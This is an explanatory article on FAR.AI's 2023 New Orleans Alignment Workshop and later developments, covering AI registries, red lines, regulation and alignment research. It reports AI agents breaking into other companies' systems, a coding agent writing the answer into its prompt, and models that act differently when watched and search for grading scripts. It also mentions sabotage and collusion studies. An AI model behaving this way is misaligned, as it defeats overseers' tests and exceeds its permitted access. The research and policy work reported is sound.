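*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later gave a mathematical account of the same problem. It traces the limits mainly to the quality of the weak teacher model and to the training objective, and advises against training the student for too long. For one class of problems, it also proves that under certain assumptions the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Researchers can measure disagreement without correct labels, so this partly answers the listener,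 but only where they have reason to believe the assumptions hold.

Burns hoped to draw many outsiders into the work and promised open-source code, $7 million in grants and over $2 million in prizes for research building on the paper. OpenAI later dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grant programme. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team.

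### A register as an off switch

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist then at the University of Toronto, disputed the belief that nobody can stop the development of ever more powerful AI. She argued that this development depends on private investment, that investors put in billions because they expect to sell the results, and that governments already control who may take part in a market. A government that can close the market to a model can therefore reduce the incentive to build it.

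Hadfield had sketched her proposal four days after signing an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. It works as follows:

1. A government sets up a national registry for large models. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, put the threshold slightly above GPT-4's capabilities.
2. Developers tell the registry, in confidence, about each model's size, training data, training methods, known capabilities and safety tests. They do not hand over the model.
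3. The law forbids anyone to sell, buy or give away an unregistered model or its services.
4. Customers and banks check the register before they do business.
5. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the registry removes it, and its developer loses access to customers and finance.
6. As officials learn more, they add conditions, such as compulsory tests or a list of prohibited users.

Hadfield relied most on the fourth step. Employers already have to check that new workers have the right to work, and banks have to check who their customers are. Governments do not pay for these checks, and companies do them because they face penalties otherwise. She presented this as an answer to Bengio's worry about single points of failure, since thousands of compliance departments would enforce the rule.

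Last, she answered Bengio's question about licensing. Under a register, developers only have to say who they are and what they have built, whereas a licence requires them to do something first, such as pass a test. She wanted the register to grow into a licensing system, but thought it unwise to delay the register until researchers knew which tests to require. *The AI Regulator's Toolbox*, a survey of policy options, warns that licensing could concentrate the market in a few companies.

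Asked about China, Hadfield said that countries could make registration a condition of access to their markets, as they do with product standards in world trade. This would put pressure on a Chinese company that wants foreign customers, but it would do little about a model built for the Chinese market or for an army. Hadfield acknowledged that her argument assumes private development for profit.

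Open models are still harder to control. Hadfield's proposed ban covers giving a model away, so it could deter a company from releasing one. But once people have downloaded a model, removing it from the register does not delete their copies, and anyone who runs it on their own computers does not need a bank or supplier to approve it. Asked about black markets, Hadfield accepted that some people would cheat, but replied that the police cannot act at all while there are no legal limits on what people do with frontier models, and that the ban would at least keep legitimate investors away.

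Nobody at the talk raised the case of a model that its developer uses only in-house, which no customer would check before buying. That case has since become pressing. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, August 2026) described how AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems from supposedly secure internal environments. Regulating the developer instead of the model, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed, is one way to close the gap. The rules would apply to any company that met certain criteria and could cover what it does before a release.

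### The International Dialogue on AI Safety

Gleave and Hadfield cited the International Dialogue on AI Safety, where scientists from China and the West had endorsed compulsory registration two months earlier. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened it at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Gleave, Hadfield, Song and Grosse all signed its statement, so the agreement on registration among the workshop's speakers is not independent support for the policy.

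CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text. It had three main proposals:

- **Registration:** governments should require it for the creation, sale or use of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies. Because this covers creation, it would reach models that a developer keeps in-house.
- **Red lines:** if an AI system crosses one, its operators must shut down every copy at once. Gleave's examples were causing a person's death and trying to replicate without human help.
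- **Spending:** leading developers should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety, and governments should fund safety research in at least the same proportion.

To explain the case for registration, Gleave said that he would have to tell his city before opening a restaurant, and the city would send an inspector, but until very recently he could have trained an enormous model without telling anybody.

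The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, spelled out the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things AI systems should not do: copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their designers or regulators about any of these. It also calls for immediate registration of large training runs as well as models, and for making access to global markets depend on meeting common standards, much as Hadfield had suggested.

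By the fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, the emphasis had moved from registration to release. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reprints the statement, which does not mention a register. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary commitments alone. They thought delay was especially important for open models, because nobody can withdraw one after its release.

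### The law in late 2026

In New Orleans, Hadfield said that parts of her proposal already appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and in the European Union's AI Act, but without the ban on unregistered models. Biden's order required developers to report very large training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The United States still has no national register of AI models. WIRED reported in July 2026 that California and New York require leading developers to publish safety reports, and that Illinois will soon require outside audits. These laws inform the public, but they do not require customers to check anything before buying.

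The federal government has also gained some control over releases by another route. An executive order of June 2026 created a framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order calls this voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

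Whether the label fits depends on whether a developer can refuse. Formally, it can, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its best models for weeks has good reason to cooperate. The arrangement also differs from Hadfield's plan. She wanted written rules to come before powers of refusal, but the White House has used such powers while declining to publish its framework, as Hiscott and colleagues reported. Her article with Cuéllar and O'Reilly had suggested export-control law as a possible starting point for a register.

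European law is closer to her design. The 2023 draft of the AI Act would have put details of large models in a public database, which Hadfield and colleagues criticised because it could expose trade secrets. The final Act instead has a form of registration in which a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the criteria for "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, and the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw the model. The Act does not require banks or ordinary customers to check that a developer has notified the Commission, so enforcement rests mainly with one central authority, which Hadfield had hoped to avoid.

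## The short talks and the reception of the recordings

FAR.AI released the recordings in February 2024. Tan published the written summary on 6 February and directed readers to the full talks on the organisation's website and YouTube channel. Each talk has its own page on the website, with a transcript.

The transcripts leave out the slides, which is a problem for the more technical short talks because some speakers ran out of time and skipped definitions. The transcripts include questions listeners asked during sessions, usually without the questioner's name. The office hours and table discussions left no public record.

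### Legg's "obvious" plan

The best-documented response to any of the recordings was to a five-minute talk by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. In *System Two Safety*, Legg (2023) suggested that the best way to build a safe AGI might be "to do the obvious thing", and asked the audience to tell him afterwards why this was a terrible idea. The title comes from psychology, where System 1 is quick, intuitive thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking.

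Legg set a modest target. A safe AGI should be at least as ethical, and as well aligned with human values, as a competent and highly ethical person. He then named three properties that any such system needs:

1. It needs a model of the world at least as good as a human's, including an understanding of people and their ethics. A powerful agent with a flaky picture of the world would make mistakes that no competent person would make.
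2. It needs robust reasoning at or above the human level, for the same reason.
3. It needs a clear specification of the values and ethics it should follow, since the alternative is an agent that follows unspecified ones.

World knowledge and reasoning are capabilities, and an agent must also be capable enough to understand a specification. Legg concluded that nobody can separate safety from capability, and that every plan for safe AGI has to solve these problems, whether or not it resembles his.

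Legg thought it plausible that AI models would reach a competent human level of knowledge and reasoning within a few years. He also thought that specifying values would not be too hard if people want fairly normal ones, because a model that understands people already knows what typical human values are, and developers only need to refer to them. Developers would then build a loop around the model in which it uses its knowledge, values and reasoning to choose the most ethical action, as an ethical person does. Legg stressed that this would fail unless the system fully had all three.

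Legg presents the properties as necessary, but his plan also needs them to be sufficient, and none of them makes an agent act on its specification. A con artist, for example, may understand ethics well and still not act on it. Legg relied on the loop for that, but he had no time to describe it.

A viewer posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, and readers responded to Legg's invitation. One objected that laboratories were already doing what Legg proposed, and guessed that at least 80% of the alignment literature responds in part to the same proposal. The same reader asked how developers would get a model that truly tries to obey the text, when training may have left it with drives that happened to earn rewards. Another thought nobody had any idea how to make an agent care about human values.

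Others questioned the specification and the wider plan. One reader said a few pages of text might be enough in easy cases, but harder ones might need a procedure for learning values from a broad sample of humanity. Another pointed out that even if Legg's system worked, other people could use similar systems to cause chaos, and that attackers might have the advantage, particularly over an AI constrained by safety rules.

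Legg's most detailed defender replied that almost all alignment work dealt with language models' quick answers, whereas Legg wanted to align their deliberation. Before acting, a system could predict the consequences of several actions and judge how well each fitted its written instructions, while people stayed closely involved to catch misreadings. The defender also thought Legg wanted no reinforcement learning in such a system, but Legg does not mention reinforcement learning in the talk. The defender still found misuse "terrifying". Legg's only visible response was to like a post on X that linked to the discussion.

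Developers have since built much of what Legg described. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, went from niche to ubiquitous in under a year, according to FAR.AI's summary of its *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). Several developers also publish specifications of how their models should behave. In December 2024 OpenAI combined reasoning with written rules in deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and how to reason about them before it answers.

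FAR.AI's summary of the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a specification from the Chinese company Alibaba. It turns six principles into 43 guidelines and ranks whose instructions take priority. Alibaba publishes it openly and uses public questionnaires to find rules that people read differently than the company intended. This is a small step towards the broad consultation that the LessWrong reader wanted. But Jiayu Shen, who presented the specification, said that checking whether a model is consistent with all of it was still an unsolved problem.

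These developments partly support Legg's defender, because overseers can read a model's deliberation. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI argued in San Diego that current models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, though he warned that this might not last. The evidence favours the sceptics on whether a model will follow its specification. Reinforcement learning has become a standard part of training, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT said in Seoul that it pushes models towards goals a computer can score, at the expense of the goals people care about. He had asked a coding agent to improve a prompt for a toy planning problem, and the agent wrote the answer into the prompt.

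Lu Wang of the University of Michigan reported a more direct test, in which Wang gave models instructions that conflicted with their values. The models complied more often when they believed someone was monitoring them, and the difference grew as the stated chance of monitoring rose. Legg's three properties do not rule out such a model, which understands what its developer wants and reasons well about its situation but does not reliably do as it is told. In an October 2025 livestream, partly transcribed in the LessWrong post *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*, OpenAI said the most important long-term safety question for superintelligence is what an AI "fundamentally" cares about.

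### Five other short talks

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, considered a future in which alignment succeeds but companies run by AI outpace those run by people. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) proposed that AI systems ask a person for approval before any consequential action, such as firing someone or making a large payment. The AI might have to teach the person the background and then quiz them, because pressing "Okay" would not be enough. Schulman expected pressure to drop the rule because it would slow things down, and feared that regulators would use it to protect jobs from automation. By December 2025, OpenAI had a model reviewing every proposed change to its internal code, to help people keep up with checking the amount of code that AI writes. Maja Trębacz, who presented the system in San Diego, warned that developers might rely on it too much.

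Aleksander Madry introduced OpenAI's Preparedness team, which would measure and forecast catastrophic risks and plan the company's response. *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (Madry, 2023) listed four areas: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. The company would set limits in advance beyond which it would halt a model's deployment or development. A listener objected that the advisory group consisted only of OpenAI staff, and Madry answered that it would also take outside advice.

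Madry also said that anyone who says a risk is not yet real needs very good evidence. That evidence has become harder to get. In Seoul, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 had scored 82% on a cybersecurity test, only three points more than its predecessor, and that the gap was small because the older model had spent longer thinking. The newest models keep improving past tens of millions of tokens of reasoning, so a dangerous model may appear safe in a test that allows much less.

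Max Tegmark of MIT wanted to make serious harm impossible, not just unlikely. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) describes a scheme in which a person writes a formal specification, and an AI writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. Nobody has to understand the proof, because a checker of about 350 lines of code can verify it. As a toy example, Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its method as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly.

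Two years later, in a second talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI could write both the program and the proof for 82% of test tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, but for only 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. All these tasks came with a formal specification, and writing one for a rule such as "do not help anyone create a pandemic" is a much harder problem.

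In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation discussed dangers that arise between AI systems (Hammond, 2023). Hammond distinguished failures to coordinate among systems with the same goal, conflict among systems with partly opposed goals, and collusion where people do not want the systems to cooperate. Several causes can combine. For example, hidden information might start a conflict, unstable dynamics might escalate it, and a lack of credible promises might then prevent a truce.

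The talk previewed a report that Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) published under the same title. Four other New Orleans speakers, including Gleave and Hadfield, co-wrote it. The report was already under way at the time of the workshop, and Hammond (2023) also gave a keynote with the same title at a separate workshop during NeurIPS. Later experiments support the report's main concern. Samuel Simko of EuroSafeAI said in Seoul that models that behave well alone may escalate a simulated arms race where a person would back down.

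Victor Veitch's *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* (2023) identified three meanings of the claim that language models represent concepts "linearly". The first is that the step from "man" to "woman" runs parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". The second is that a simple classifier can tell from a model's internal state whether the output will be in French. The third is that adding a fixed vector to that state changes the language of the output and nothing else. Veitch proved that these meanings coincide when angles are measured in a way that puts concepts that can vary independently, such as sex and language, at right angles.

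*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) supported the theory with experiments on Llama 2. In Seoul, Atticus Geiger, who had also spoken in New Orleans, said that models store concepts in curved, multidimensional shapes and that the common assumption of one direction per concept is therefore false. Veitch's proof can still hold, since he set out to define a linear representation, not to show that every concept has one. But a tool that looks for a single direction may miss much of what a model represents.

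The remaining short talks included ones on the impossibility of strong watermarks for AI output, secret collusion between AI agents, and images that fool both machines and people.

### Evidence of the reception

Tan reported positive feedback from attendees and called the workshop a catalyst that brought alignment "into the mainstream". Tan gave no survey results, quotations or examples to support this, and FAR.AI does not appear to have published a survey elsewhere. *What's New at FAR.AI* names no project or collaboration that began at the workshop.

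The claim about the mainstream is also hard to fit with the order of events, since the statement on extinction risk and the Bletchley declaration both came before the workshop. The workshop may have made alignment more respectable among machine-learning researchers, but Tan wrote less than two months after it, too early to tell.

FAR.AI quotes praise from two participants on its *Events* page. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind calls the Alignment Workshop "my go-to event in alignment", and Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin found it the most productive academic event, for the time it took, that he had attended. Both gave short talks in New Orleans, but their praise is for the workshop series, and FAR.AI chose which comments to publish.

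No attendee seems to have published an independent account of the New Orleans workshop. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, Lim (2026) gives one of the 2026 London workshop, as a newcomer who had found the bar for attending higher than expected. Confidentiality may partly explain the lack of accounts from New Orleans. All conversations at the Seoul workshop were off the record by default, according to its event page, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), and New Orleans may have had a similar rule.

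The only certain cases of reuse come from the speakers themselves. Evans recommended his own talk in his primer, and Bengio linked to his keynote. *8.5 Debate*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, repeatedly cites "Bowman, 2024", including for a picture of a screen for human judges. The year matches the release of Bowman's recording, and his talk also used medical research as an example, but the citation could refer to other work of his from that year. A reading list in sevdeawesome's *A Review of Weak to Strong Generalization* includes a "Collin Burns Presentation", which may be the New Orleans talk.

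### The later workshops

FAR.AI held further Alignment Workshops in Vienna and the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. More than 150 people attended the *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) in April 2025, and over 300 came to San Diego that December, about twice as many as in New Orleans. The *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) drew more than 200 in March, and the one-day meeting in Seoul drew nearly 200 in July. The series has lasted, but attendance is a poor measure of its influence because the organisers decide how many people to admit.

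The themes of 2023 all returned in San Diego, but speakers now reported behaviour that had been mostly a prediction in New Orleans. Evans had worried that a future model might recognise a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research now described models that searched for grading scripts and adjusted their answers when they detected a test. The rate of such awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Bowman, who had presented early experiments on debate in 2023, discussed Anthropic's 60-page assessment of whether Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, including nine routes to catastrophic harm.

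Debate had a mixed record by 2026. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute said at a meeting in London that it can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases, much as a listener had warned Bowman. At the same meeting, Rory Greig of Google DeepMind showed that debate can make it harder for a model to manipulate an AI judge during training.

Speakers on governance now talked more about how to check that a system is safe. Hadfield, who had proposed a register in 2023, used her London keynote to call for independent organisations that would verify AI systems against safety standards, supported by liability law and insurance. Gleave thought the main obstacle was that no such standard existed, and in Seoul he asked for one that would assure a system's safety with better than 99% confidence. Benchmarks by Stephan Rabanser of Princeton suggested that models were still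 far from this level, since accuracy had climbed steadily over recent generations while reliability had stayed almost flat.

In November 2026, FAR.AI's *Events* page listed policy conferences in Brussels and Washington for 2027, but no further Alignment Workshop.
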